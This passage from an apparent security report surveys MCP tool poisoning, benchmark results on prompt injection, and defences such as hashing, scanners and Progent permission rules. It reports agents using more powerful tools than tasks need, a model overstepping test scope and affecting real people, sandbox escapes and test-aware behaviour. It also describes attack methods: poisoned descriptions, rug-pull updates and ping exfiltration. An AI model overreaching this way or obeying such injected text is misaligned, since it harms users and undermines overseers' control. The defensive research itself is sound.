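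In several of the examples, the attacker tries to make the agent shut down a running process on the machine, which is closer to a system command than most of what MCPTox appears to test. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models and observed attack success rates of up to 75.83 per cent. This figure isn't comparable with o1-mini's 72.8 per cent in MCPTox, because in some of Zhang and colleagues' attacks the agent only has to choose the wrong tool, whereas in MCPTox it has to carry out a malicious action with the right one.

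*MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) tests models on real servers with multi-step tasks in five areas: web browsing, financial analysis, navigation, code repositories and web search. Its 20 types of attack come from the server, the host application or the user. Every model tested was vulnerable. Models that did better at their tasks tended to resist attacks less well, and none was strong at both.

### Models released in 2026

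Most developers have since replaced the models tested in these benchmarks. The main evidence on current models comes from system cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model, and from contests in which outsiders try to mislead agents.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a three-week contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. They hid instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email, and an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and concealed it from the user. Of more than 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 per cent. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 per cent, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent. Participants kept finding new successful attacks at a roughly constant rate until the contest ended.

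Anthropic later helped build a benchmark with Gray Swan and two government institutes, because its models had nearly reached the maximum score on an older one. TechFeed reports that the new benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces. Attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in the summer of 2026, succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with a single attempt and 2.0 per cent with 15. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent.

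The relation between those pairs of numbers is informative. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

which gives about 3.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 7.2 per cent for Opus 4.8. Both observed rates are lower. This suggests that successes cluster, so that some attacks work repeatedly while most never work at all. For tool poisoning that is bad news, because a supplier who finds a description that works on a particular model can give the same text to everyone who connects the tool.

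Other results from 2026 point the same way, with some exceptions:

- Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are versions of one model with different safeguards, came out in June. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the system card that attacks on coding tasks, adapted over 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time, against 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, but it rates the model's overall resistance to attacks as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8.
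- Opus 5.5, from September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every test of injected instructions in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The same summary warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.
- A leaderboard entry, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)*, gives rates from May for several developers' models. GPT-5.3-Codex followed instructions planted in emails 20 per cent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 only 2 per cent. With 50 cases per model, that last figure is a single success.

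The progress looks real, at least for Anthropic's models, which supply most of the evidence. But the contest and the leaderboard test instructions in the material an agent reads, and the system-card results mostly seem to as well. As the InjecAgent comparison showed, resistance to those instructions is a poor guide to resistance to instructions in tool descriptions. Attackers could now have more success with poisoned descriptions, because the main training-based defence concerns tool results. It is also quite possible that the newest models resist poisoned descriptions much better than o1-mini did. Running MCPTox again would test this and is not difficult, since Inspect Evals' *MCPTox* page gives the commands, though it has no scores for newer models.

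### Overreach without an attacker

An agent can also use more access than its task needs when nobody has tried to mislead it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) measured how often agents choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. An example would be the documentation assistant using run_command to print install.md instead of opening the file with read_file.

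Their definition compares tools by privilege level. Let p(t) be the level of tool t, and let Uᵢ(x) be the tools that could complete task x and that the agent hasn't yet ruled out at step i. Choosing a tool t_h is over-privileged if

there is a tool t_ℓ in Uᵢ(x) with p(t_ℓ) < p(t_h).

Ji and colleagues' definition is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance which actions a real task requires. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by constructing tasks whose requirements are known. Each of their 544 scenarios offers three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege tools, any of which can complete the task by itself. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this. The agent has up to five turns, and the lower-privilege tools sometimes return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error.

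Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 per cent of scenarios. Among the small open models, Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9 per cent and LLaMA-3.1-8B in 55.9 per cent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. The most common kinds of overreach, which also matter most on a real machine, were using administrator rights where a user's would do and skipping a validation or approval step.

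GPT-5.2 turned to more powerful tools much more often after weaker ones failed. It used a more powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in another 13, and after trying two in 35. Some of this seems forgivable, since a person whose first two tools had failed might also try something stronger before a third of the same kind. But an attacker who controls a server could exploit this behavior by making its tools fail, since an agent that responds to errors by calling run_command doesn't need a malicious instruction to do so.

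Ordinary safety training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests without teaching it to use the least powerful tool for a harmless job. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut a small Qwen model's score on a separate test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7, but the same model's rate of unnecessary privilege use rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. A small Mistral model's rate of unnecessary privilege use fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent.

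Telling agents in the system prompt to prefer weaker tools, and to retry before moving to stronger ones, reduced their unnecessary use of powerful tools, but the effect faded once tools began to fail. Yang and colleagues got better results by training models against this habit, first on worked examples that compared the tools' permissions and then with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning gave the highest reward for finishing the task with a weaker tool and the heaviest penalty for using a powerful tool without trying a weaker one first.

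After this training, Qwen3-8B still used a powerful tool unnecessarily in 27.02 per cent of scenarios, down from 64.9 per cent. The rate after training was 39.71 per cent for the smaller Qwen3-4B and 18.93 per cent for a version of it that reasons before acting. Scores on general tests barely changed. The largest drop, on a test of tool use, was about 4 per cent of the original score. These are large improvements, but the training scenarios followed the same design as the test scenarios, and all of the tools were simulated.

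Larger models have overreached in more serious ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general releases.

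Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, seems less likely to escape from a sandbox, the boundary that an operating system enforces around a program. Kovacs (2026) reports this result from Anthropic's controlled tests in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

The improvement may not carry over fully to ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a finding from the model's system card. In 43 per cent of transcripts from a separate behavioural audit, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so it is unclear how far to discount the good sandbox results, if at all.

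### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both concluded that stronger models are often easier to attack, because they are better at following instructions and using tools. This is plausible because a model that carries out a planted instruction has to connect it to the user's request, pick the right tool and fill in valid arguments. A weak model may look secure because it fails at one of these steps, just as it may fail at the user's task. Zhang and colleagues added a measure of both security and useful work, called net resilient performance, partly to deal with this trade-off.

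The claim that more capable models are more vulnerable was shaky as a general rule even in 2025. The most vulnerable models in MCPTox included o1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4, all small for their time. The Qwen3 family provides better evidence for the claim, because its larger model was more vulnerable than its smaller one and reasoning increased vulnerability. Those models had similar training, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of capability.

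Training also changes between generations, and the newest results mostly contradict the claim. Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 and gave way less than half as often. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports further gains in both capability and resistance to injected instructions. Small models can improve too. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for quick, repetitive jobs, has improved at resisting such instructions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, which involved no attacker, the two small open models overreached most and some of the strongest models overreached least.

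Reasoning may work in a similar way. It made Qwen3 more likely to obey a poisoned description, but after Yang and colleagues' training, the small reasoning model overreached about half as often as the small non-reasoning one. Perhaps reasoning mainly strengthens whatever behavior a model learned in training.

However, more capable models are not necessarily better at resisting planted instructions. In the small email test from May, GPT-5.3-Codex followed them more than three times as often as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which both did so 6 per cent of the time. A team that switches to a stronger model from another developer could therefore end up with an agent that is easier to mislead.

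## Checking tool descriptions before and after installation

Whoever deploys an agent can read its tool descriptions before the model receives them. The check has five steps: finding out who publishes the server, reading everything the model will receive from it, removing the tools the task doesn't need, recording a fingerprint of each tool's definition, and blocking any tool whose definition changes until someone reviews it again. An agent framework, the software library that developers use to connect a model to its tools, could do much of this automatically, but so far the popular ones don't.

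### What the frameworks leave out

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in each of twelve frameworks, one of which was a bare connection through OpenAI's API that served as a baseline. In each test, the agent connected to a legitimate server, which could handle files and send web requests, and to a malicious one with poisoned tools. Unlike in MCPTox, the tools actually ran. The user's request was harmless. A shared folder held a planted secret, and a web server standing in for the attacker's logged whatever it received.

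Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 tests that gave a clear result, or 22.9 per cent. A test counted as a success if the agent read the planted file, or made a call that contained the secret or the attacker's address. The stand-in server received the secret in only 255 tests, under 3 per cent. That figure probably understates the danger, because in 1,067 of the successes the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the call and sent nothing on, but where a real attacker could have read the arguments.

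Nine of the frameworks had success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. The three exceptions owed their results to design choices that had nothing to do with tool poisoning:

- AG2 had a rate of 4.6 per cent, because the way it runs tools rarely let the agent complete the final step of sending data out.
- Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6 per cent. It refuses to register two tools with the same name, and in 14 scenarios the malicious tool had copied a legitimate tool's name.
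- smolagents had a rate of 34.4 per cent. It presents tools to the model as Python code, and Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that safety training on ordinary tool definitions doesn't carry over to that form.

Even among the nine similar frameworks, a single model's rate could vary widely, by 36.5 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick. The framework therefore affects the rate, but in a way that a developer could not easily plan for.

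The choice of model mattered more. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 per cent for Amazon's Nova Pro, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 12.4 per cent. This is good evidence that some recent models resist poisoned descriptions, which the system cards did not establish. Opus 4.8 also refused outright, citing the poisoned description, in 223 of 530 tests, far more often than any model in MCPTox. But the scenarios follow published techniques, so the newest models may have been trained on similar text. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the attack as an injection but still carried it out.

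Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' code and found that every framework passes tool descriptions from the server to the model unchecked. None checks for embedded instructions, encoded text, web addresses or unusual length. None lets a developer set a length limit or a list of approved descriptions, and none compares a server's latest tool list with an earlier one. Some have features that resemble a check. For example, Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, but it doesn't inspect the description that led to the call.

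The researchers filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft pointed out that the attacker must already control a server, and that its documentation describes servers as trusted. The company behind Haystack expects users to vet a third-party server as they would any other outside service. These positions are defensible for the maker of a library, but they leave checking tool descriptions to whoever deploys the agent. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) mapped existing defences onto the parts of an MCP system and found persistent gaps in the host application and the supply chain, where these checks belong.

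### Who publishes the server

The usual signals for judging a server are weak. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353. A project's GitHub stars did not correlate with the number of weaknesses found. After allowing for the size and age of the code, popularity gave some protection, but recent maintenance and a declared licence gave none. It is more useful to check whether the company whose service the tool uses publishes the server, and whether that company's website links to it.

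A server's name in the registry isn't enough to identify it, because what the name points to can change. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. A reviewer should therefore record the server's address, or the exact package version, as well as its name.

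A history of unannounced changes is a warning sign. In Kraishan's data, servers with such a history had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. This is only a correlation, and the scanner that produced the findings was often wrong. A manual check of 294 findings confirmed 56 per cent.

### Reading what the model will receive

The text to review is the server's response to the tools/list request, not the description on its registry page. In the official registry, that description is a summary of at most 100 characters (Bharti, 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*), and the registry doesn't store tool definitions. To get them, the reviewer has to connect to the server and save the whole response. For a local server, this means running a stranger's code, so the reviewer should use a machine or account with nothing worth stealing.

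The review should cover each tool's description, the text attached to each argument, and the annotations, since instructions planted in annotations worked in 24.3 per cent of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. It should also use the raw text, because some published attacks hide instructions in characters that don't display. (None of the 209 tests of that kind succeeded.)

A human reviewer has the advantage of knowing what the tool is for. The addition tool in the Invariant Labs demonstration, for example, had no reason to mention private files. An instruction to hide something from the user rarely has an innocent explanation. False statements, like the one in the Trail of Bits demonstration, are harder to catch because the reviewer has to know they are false.

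The reviewer should then remove every tool the task doesn't need. The documentation assistant can summarise three files without run_command or the second server's date converter. Removing them leaves the reviewer less text to read and the assistant fewer tools to misuse if it follows an instruction the reviewer missed. If two remaining tools have the same name, the reviewer should remove one.

### What scanners catch

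Reading every description is slow, and several companies offer scanners that do it automatically. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner to see how much scanning would help. It flags any description that contains a command followed by a tool name or web address, contains encoded text, or is longer than 500 characters. They ran it on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers.

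| Check | Scenarios with a flagged description | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The scanner missed 25 scenarios. In some, the instruction was outside the description, such as in a tool's result. In others, the wording didn't match the patterns.

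Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mention another tool for a good reason, such as telling the model to use a text-reading tool instead. Shadowing attacks have the same form, so a stricter pattern would probably raise more false alarms and a looser one would miss more attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli therefore call scanning a partial control. It makes the most obvious attacks harder, and they recommend combining it with checks for changed definitions and checks on tool results.

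The false alarms would take up most of a reviewer's time, because poisoned descriptions seem to be rare. Kraishan's scan found no overt case in 14,353 servers, although it too would have missed disguised ones. If one in 1,000 descriptions were malicious, then at the rates in the table the scanner would raise about 72 false alarms in 1,000 descriptions and would probably miss the malicious one.

Commercial scanners have not done clearly better. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), Cisco's scanner, using only pattern rules, caught 15.9 per cent of tampered cases with a false-alarm rate of 16.3 per cent, so a flag was almost no evidence of tampering. The scanner can also use a language model to judge the descriptions. According to *VIPER-MCP* (2026), this method tends to label legitimately powerful tools unsafe, and it misses flaws in the server's code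 because the description doesn't reveal them. In an earlier test of twelve kinds of attack, reported in *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), Invariant Labs' mcp-scan detected 4 of the 120 malicious servers.

A scanner is still worth running, because it takes little effort and may catch something a tired reader would overlook. But a clean result isn't a reason to skip reading the tool descriptions.

### Rug pulls and hashes

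A supplier can offer a harmless tool, wait until people approve it, and then change it. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several forms, in which the supplier may replace the tool's description, redirect the server's address, alter the code, or let in a malicious dependency.

A hash makes a changed description easy to detect. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and always gives the same code for the same text. As a toy example, number the letters from a = 1 to z = 26, multiply each letter's number by its position in the word, add up the results and keep the last two digits. For "read" this gives

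18 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 47

and for "reads" the extra letter adds 19 × 5 = 95, making 142, so the code is 42. Someone who had written down only the 47 would know that the word had changed. The toy version has just 100 possible codes, so many other words also give 47. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose output is usually written as 64 characters, and which cryptographers designed so that finding two texts with the same code is impractical.

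When approving a tool, the reviewer records a hash of its definition. The application recomputes the hash whenever it loads the tool list and withholds any tool whose hash doesn't match. It shouldn't wait for the server to announce changes, since a malicious supplier can choose not to announce them. Keeping the full text of the definition also helps, because a hash shows that something changed but not what.

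A hash used to detect changes to a tool has to cover its name, description and whole schema. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, built a test server that changed its read_file tool mid-session. The new version removed a restriction on which files the tool could read and added an argument for a web address, but kept the same name and description. Versions of mcp-scan that hashed only the description gave no warning, and later versions removed the feature.

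Small differences in how programs process text can also cause false alarms. When Bharti recomputed the hashes in a database of descriptions, 34 of 781 wrongly appeared out of date because the original program had removed surrounding spaces and the new one hadn't.

Users can't assume that their application makes these checks. Ameur and colleagues examined eight MCP clients and scanners in September 2026 and could determine the behaviour of six. None of the six prompted for new approval when a tool's schema changed to allow more than before. VS Code, for example, ties approvals to the tool's name, so they remain valid after the change. Vercel's software kit detects changed definitions only if the developer turns the feature on.

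Vercel's *Generate static AI SDK tools from MCP servers* describes another approach, in which the developer copies the approved tool definitions into the project's own code. The model reads this copy, so new descriptions from the supplier never reach it, although its tool calls still go to the original server.

The main drawback of hashing is that honest suppliers often change their tools. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the published versions of 515 servers and found that 32.5 per cent of the original tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1 per cent had gone. Ameur and colleagues calculated that, across 604 releases of 39 servers over 21 months, hashing the full definition would have required a reviewer to give 2,004 new approvals for existing tools, 807 of them for changes to the description or title alone.

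Ameur and colleagues' rule ignores changes of wording and requires approval only when the new schema might allow something the old one didn't, which cuts the number of approvals to 645. That suits their purpose of stopping a tool's formal powers from growing unnoticed. It would be a mistake to use the rule as a defence against tool poisoning, because attackers put the injected instruction in the wording. A better way to save time is to show the reviewer only the changed lines.

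### Code that changes behind the same description

A matching hash means that the definition hasn't changed since the reviewer approved it. If the definition was already malicious then, the hash will still match. The hash also covers only the definition, so the supplier can change what the server does without changing the hash.

A tool's behavior can change after approval even without an attacker. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, using the same package versions throughout, and seven began to give different responses. They propose recording a tool's responses to a set of test calls at approval and comparing them later. This would catch many substitutions, but not a tool that gives the right answer while also sending the user's data elsewhere.

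In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) had an agent accept a harmless program for tidying text, then replaced it with an update that still tidied text but also took a harmful action. Depending on the test, the update sent a fake credential to another server, placed an order through a test service, or overwrote an unrelated file. All seven frameworks in the study, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, ran the new code with the permissions they had given the old. The paper reports a success rate of 100.0 per cent in the main experiment, while its abstract gives 97.6 per cent overall. The user nearly always got the tidied text as well. A model's resistance to injected instructions does not prevent this attack, because the harmful behaviour is in the tool's code and the model never reads an injected instruction.

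Kan and colleagues added a scanner that uses a language model to compare a tool's code with its description at installation. When they submitted the malicious version as a new tool, the scanner rejected it in all 105 rounds. The same code got in as an update because nobody ran the scanner again. When they did run it on updates, it rejected 98.3 per cent of the malicious ones. Updates should get at least the same review as new tools, because they contain new code that inherits the permissions already granted.

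But the same reviewer rejected only 6.7 per cent of the updates after Kan and colleagues disguised the malicious code. Accepting small updates without review didn't work either, because any size limit strict enough to stop all three malicious updates also blocked 22 of 40 legitimate ones. Running each update in isolation and monitoring its behaviour was more reliable. It raised an alert for all 30 malicious runs and none of the 30 harmless ones, but missed a malicious version that stayed inactive in the test environment.

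For a local server, the deployer can pin the package version, hash the code and its dependencies, and repeat the review before accepting an update. Pinning the version also stops the automatic updates that Li and Gao warned about. For a remote server, the deployer usually can't see the code, and the supplier can change it at any time. The deployer can check who runs the server and that the model is reading the approved text, but not what happens to the data in a call.

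None of these studies measured how often a careful human reader misses a poisoned description, so it isn't safe to assume that readers catch every one. Most of the steps depend on the reader's judgement, because a hash only preserves what the reader decided. Removing run_command helps even when the reader has missed something. But the documentation assistant needs read_file, so a missed instruction could still lead the assistant to misuse it.

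## Setting permission rules for tool calls

Permission rules limit what an agent can do with the tools it keeps by allowing or blocking each call based on the tool's name and arguments. Without such rules, the documentation assistant's read_file can open the user's SSH key as easily as install.md. Ordinary software applies the rules before the tool runs, so even if the model follows a poisoned description, only the calls the rules allow will run.

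Most research on least privilege for agents puts the permission check outside the model, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) explain that a system prompt can't replace this check, because training and prompting make a model less likely to propose a bad call but don't work every time and leave no record of a decision to audit. They would use the model's own resistance as a first filter and rely on the outside check for the final decision.

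### Five levels of access

Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which a deployer can narrow an agent's access. For the documentation assistant, they might look like this:

| Level | What it limits | Documentation assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | The tools the model can see | read_file and write_file, but not run_command |
| Invocation | When the agent may call each tool | No writing until it has read all three files |
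| Argument | The file, recipient or amount in a call | Reads in the project folder, writes to summary.md |
| Data | What the tool's result gives the model | File contents with any passwords removed |
| Delegation | What another agent receives | A spelling checker gets the summary's text and no tools |

The tool inventory is the easiest level to narrow, but permitting a tool permits every use of it. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a payment tool, which lets the model send money to anyone once it is on the list of permitted tools.

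*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking task in which the legitimate call and the attacker's call use the same tool to change different standing orders, so only a rule that checks the call's arguments can allow one and block the other.

A user's limits can get lost when one agent delegates to another. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment, and the agent passes it to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent's credentials are valid, so the payment goes through.

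Even with all five levels narrowed, a series of individually harmless calls can cause harm. Reading a private file may be fine, and so may sending an email, but reading the file and then sending an email could leak its contents. Rules applied to each call separately can't catch this, so some systems track where information came from.

### Rules for the documentation assistant

The assistant's user, or whoever set it up, could write these rules by hand:

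1. Allow read_file if the file is inside /home/user/project.
2. Allow write_file if the file is /home/user/project/summary.md.
3. Block every other call.

The application also leaves run_command out of the list it gives the model. If the model names the tool anyway, rule 3 blocks the call. The three kinds of injected request then turn out as follows:

| Injected request | Call the model proposes | Result |
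|---|---|---|
| Read a protected file | read_file on the user's SSH key | Blocked, because the file is outside the project folder |
| Run a system command | run_command with any text | Blocked, because no rule allows the tool |
| Install a package | run_command to start a package manager | Blocked for the same reason |

The rules apply wherever an instruction came from, even if nothing has identified it as an attack. Rule 3 also blocks calls to any other connected tool, such as the date converter, so a malicious server can't collect data through an extra argument, as one did in the Invariant Labs demonstration.

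The assistant could still read any passwords left in the project folder and copy them into summary.md. Naming the three files in rule 1 would prevent this, but would also block a fourth file if the summary needed one. A compromise is to keep the folder rule and add a higher-priority rule that forbids access to known secret files. The rules also can't check the content of what the assistant writes, so they wouldn't block a false statement in the summary.

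Restricting writes to one file also helps against attacks that change files the agent will obey later. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Amp, a coding agent that could edit its own settings file. An injected instruction made Amp add commands to the list it could run without asking. Under rule 2, the documentation assistant couldn't change its own settings or an AGENTS.md file. Whatever rules a deployer chooses, they have to be in a file the agent can't edit.

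### Why paths must be resolved first

It would be unsafe to enforce Rule 1 by checking only whether the text of the requested path begins with /home/user/project, because a path that starts in that folder can lead out of it.

In a path, two dots mean "go up one folder". The path /home/user/project/../notes.txt therefore begins with the project folder's path but leads to notes.txt in the user's home directory. A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, can have the same effect without the two dots. A check that only compares the start of the path also wrongly matches the neighbouring folder /home/user/project-old, because its path begins with the same characters.

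The program that applies the rule should therefore first resolve the path to the file's full location, following every link and replacing every ".." with the parent folder it stands for. It can then compare the result with the project folder's path, one folder name at a time. For a new file such as summary.md, the program resolves the folder that will contain it. It also has to check whether summary.md already exists there as a link to somewhere else.

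Even then, another program could swap a file for a link after the check and before the tool opens it. It helps if the tool opens the exact file that was checked instead of looking up the path again. The operating system can better prevent this because it can enforce a limit when a file opens.

### Why matching command text works badly

A resolved path identifies one file, but a command line is more like a short program. Before running it, the shell fills in variables, expands wildcards and runs any commands nested inside it. The text that a rule checks is therefore not quite what the computer will run. There are also many ways to write the same action, so nobody can list all the dangerous commands.

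A list of permitted commands is safer, but every command on it has to be harmless with any arguments the model might supply. Christodorescu and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown machines, but ran ping, which tests whether another machine responds, without asking. A researcher showed that an injected instruction could use ping to send out secrets such as API keys, because looking up a machine's address already sends a message to the outside world.

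*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, proposes approving a command automatically only if the checking program interprets it exactly as the shell will. A person has to approve any command the program can't interpret with certainty, which means more approval prompts. This strict standard is evidently hard to meet, since Joshi's own application failed this item on the checklist.

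For most tasks, replacing the general tool with narrow ones is easier. If the assistant has to rebuild the project's website, it could have a build_site tool that takes no arguments and always runs the same program. The model then chooses only whether to call the tool. The tool is safe only if the assistant can't edit the program or anything the program runs, which is another reason for rule 2.

### How Progent drafts and checks rules

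Handwritten rules suit an assistant that does the same job every day. A general assistant gets a different request each time, and few users would write new rules for each one. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, propose that a language model draft the rules while ordinary software enforces them. Progent works in five steps:

1. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the definitions of the available tools. It drafts a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, a numerical limit or a text pattern.
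2. When the agent proposes a call, Progent checks the rules that forbid calls to that tool and then those that allow them. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.
3. After a blocked call, the agent receives a message with the reason, so that it can try something else and finish the task.
4. After each call, the drafting model decides whether the result could change what the agent needs. It makes this decision without seeing the result, which an attacker may have written. If the answer is yes, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.
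5. A solver compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

The comparison in the last step is exact. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion if not. There are far too many possible calls to check one by one, so Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P blocks. If no such call exists, the update is a narrowing.

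Suppose the documentation assistant's first policy allows it to read the three named files and write summary.md. An update that removes install.md from the allowed files because the assistant has already read it is a narrowing. If usage.md refers to advanced.md and the update adds that file, the solver finds a newly permitted call, so the update is an expansion. An update that makes both changes is also an expansion, because one newly permitted call is enough.

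The set of allowed calls can therefore shrink but never grow between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker manipulates the drafting model during the task, because the solver's check doesn't depend on that model's judgement. But the solver can't determine whether an expansion is justified. Requests to read advanced.md and the SSH key are both expansions, so whoever approves them has to know the difference.

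Where the check runs also affects which tools it covers. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers without changes to the agent's code, but the proxy can't check calls to tools built into the application. If read_file were built in, its calls would not pass through the proxy. Developers can cover built-in tools by adding Progent to the application itself, which takes a few lines of code.

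### What the Progent tests measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that hide injected instructions in tool results. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten scenarios and five attack templates. In the main tests, GPT-4o was both the agent and the drafting model.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without a defence. A simpler defence, in which a model chose the necessary tools and removed the others, let more attacks through on AgentDojo and completed fewer tasks, because it couldn't restrict a tool's arguments.

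Shi and colleagues also varied how Progent handled updates on AgentDojo:

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The headline figure of 1.0 per cent comes from the set-up that approved every expansion, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. That makes the result more impressive, but it also means that the solver blocked nothing in those runs. The improvement came from the rules the drafting model chose and Progent's strict enforcement of them, so it depends on how well that model resists manipulation. The result of 0 per cent assumes a security-conscious reviewer, who would reject, for example, an expansion that allowed payments to anyone.

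Only 6 per cent of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. This is encouraging, but the number of prompts a user would see in a day also depends on how many updates there are. A user who also reviewed the first policy, as in the last row of the table, would make at least one decision per task.

The AgentDojo runs also included a general rule that allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools. The runs are therefore better evidence about payments and messages than about protected files, where the rules need to stop the read itself.

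Progent also helped models that were already fairly resistant. It cut the attack success rate from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, and from 4.8 to 0.3 per cent with Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injected instructions. Newer models start from a lower rate, so rules would prevent fewer attacks, but they would still cover cases where the model fails.

### When the drafting model reads a poisoned description

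None of these tests covered tool poisoning. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls what tools return, and they treat everything the drafting model reads at the start, including the tool definitions, as trusted. They tried three attacks on the drafting model, one of them automated, but all three used text placed in tool results, and they raised the success rate only slightly.

A poisoned tool description could get around Progent's solver, the part that offers a guarantee. If a date converter's description falsely stated that read_file needs some private file to work, the drafting model might allow access to that file in its first policy. The solver would not detect the problem, because it compares later policies with the first one, which Progent normally accepts automatically. Nobody seems to have measured how often this would happen.

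Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful tools, and the model that drafted the rules allowed them. Shi and colleagues think a person would also have had trouble telling them apart. When they wrote the rules by hand, using their own knowledge of the tools, the attack success rate fell to zero.

A sensible precaution is to write some limits by hand and let the model draft rules only within them. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a design in which the owner of the data sets an upper limit on permissions and each agent's own policy can only lower it. Similarly, in Progent, a fixed rule that forbids a call overrides anything the model drafts. For the documentation assistant, a fixed rule forbidding run_command and another forbidding reads outside the project folder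 would block all three injected requests.

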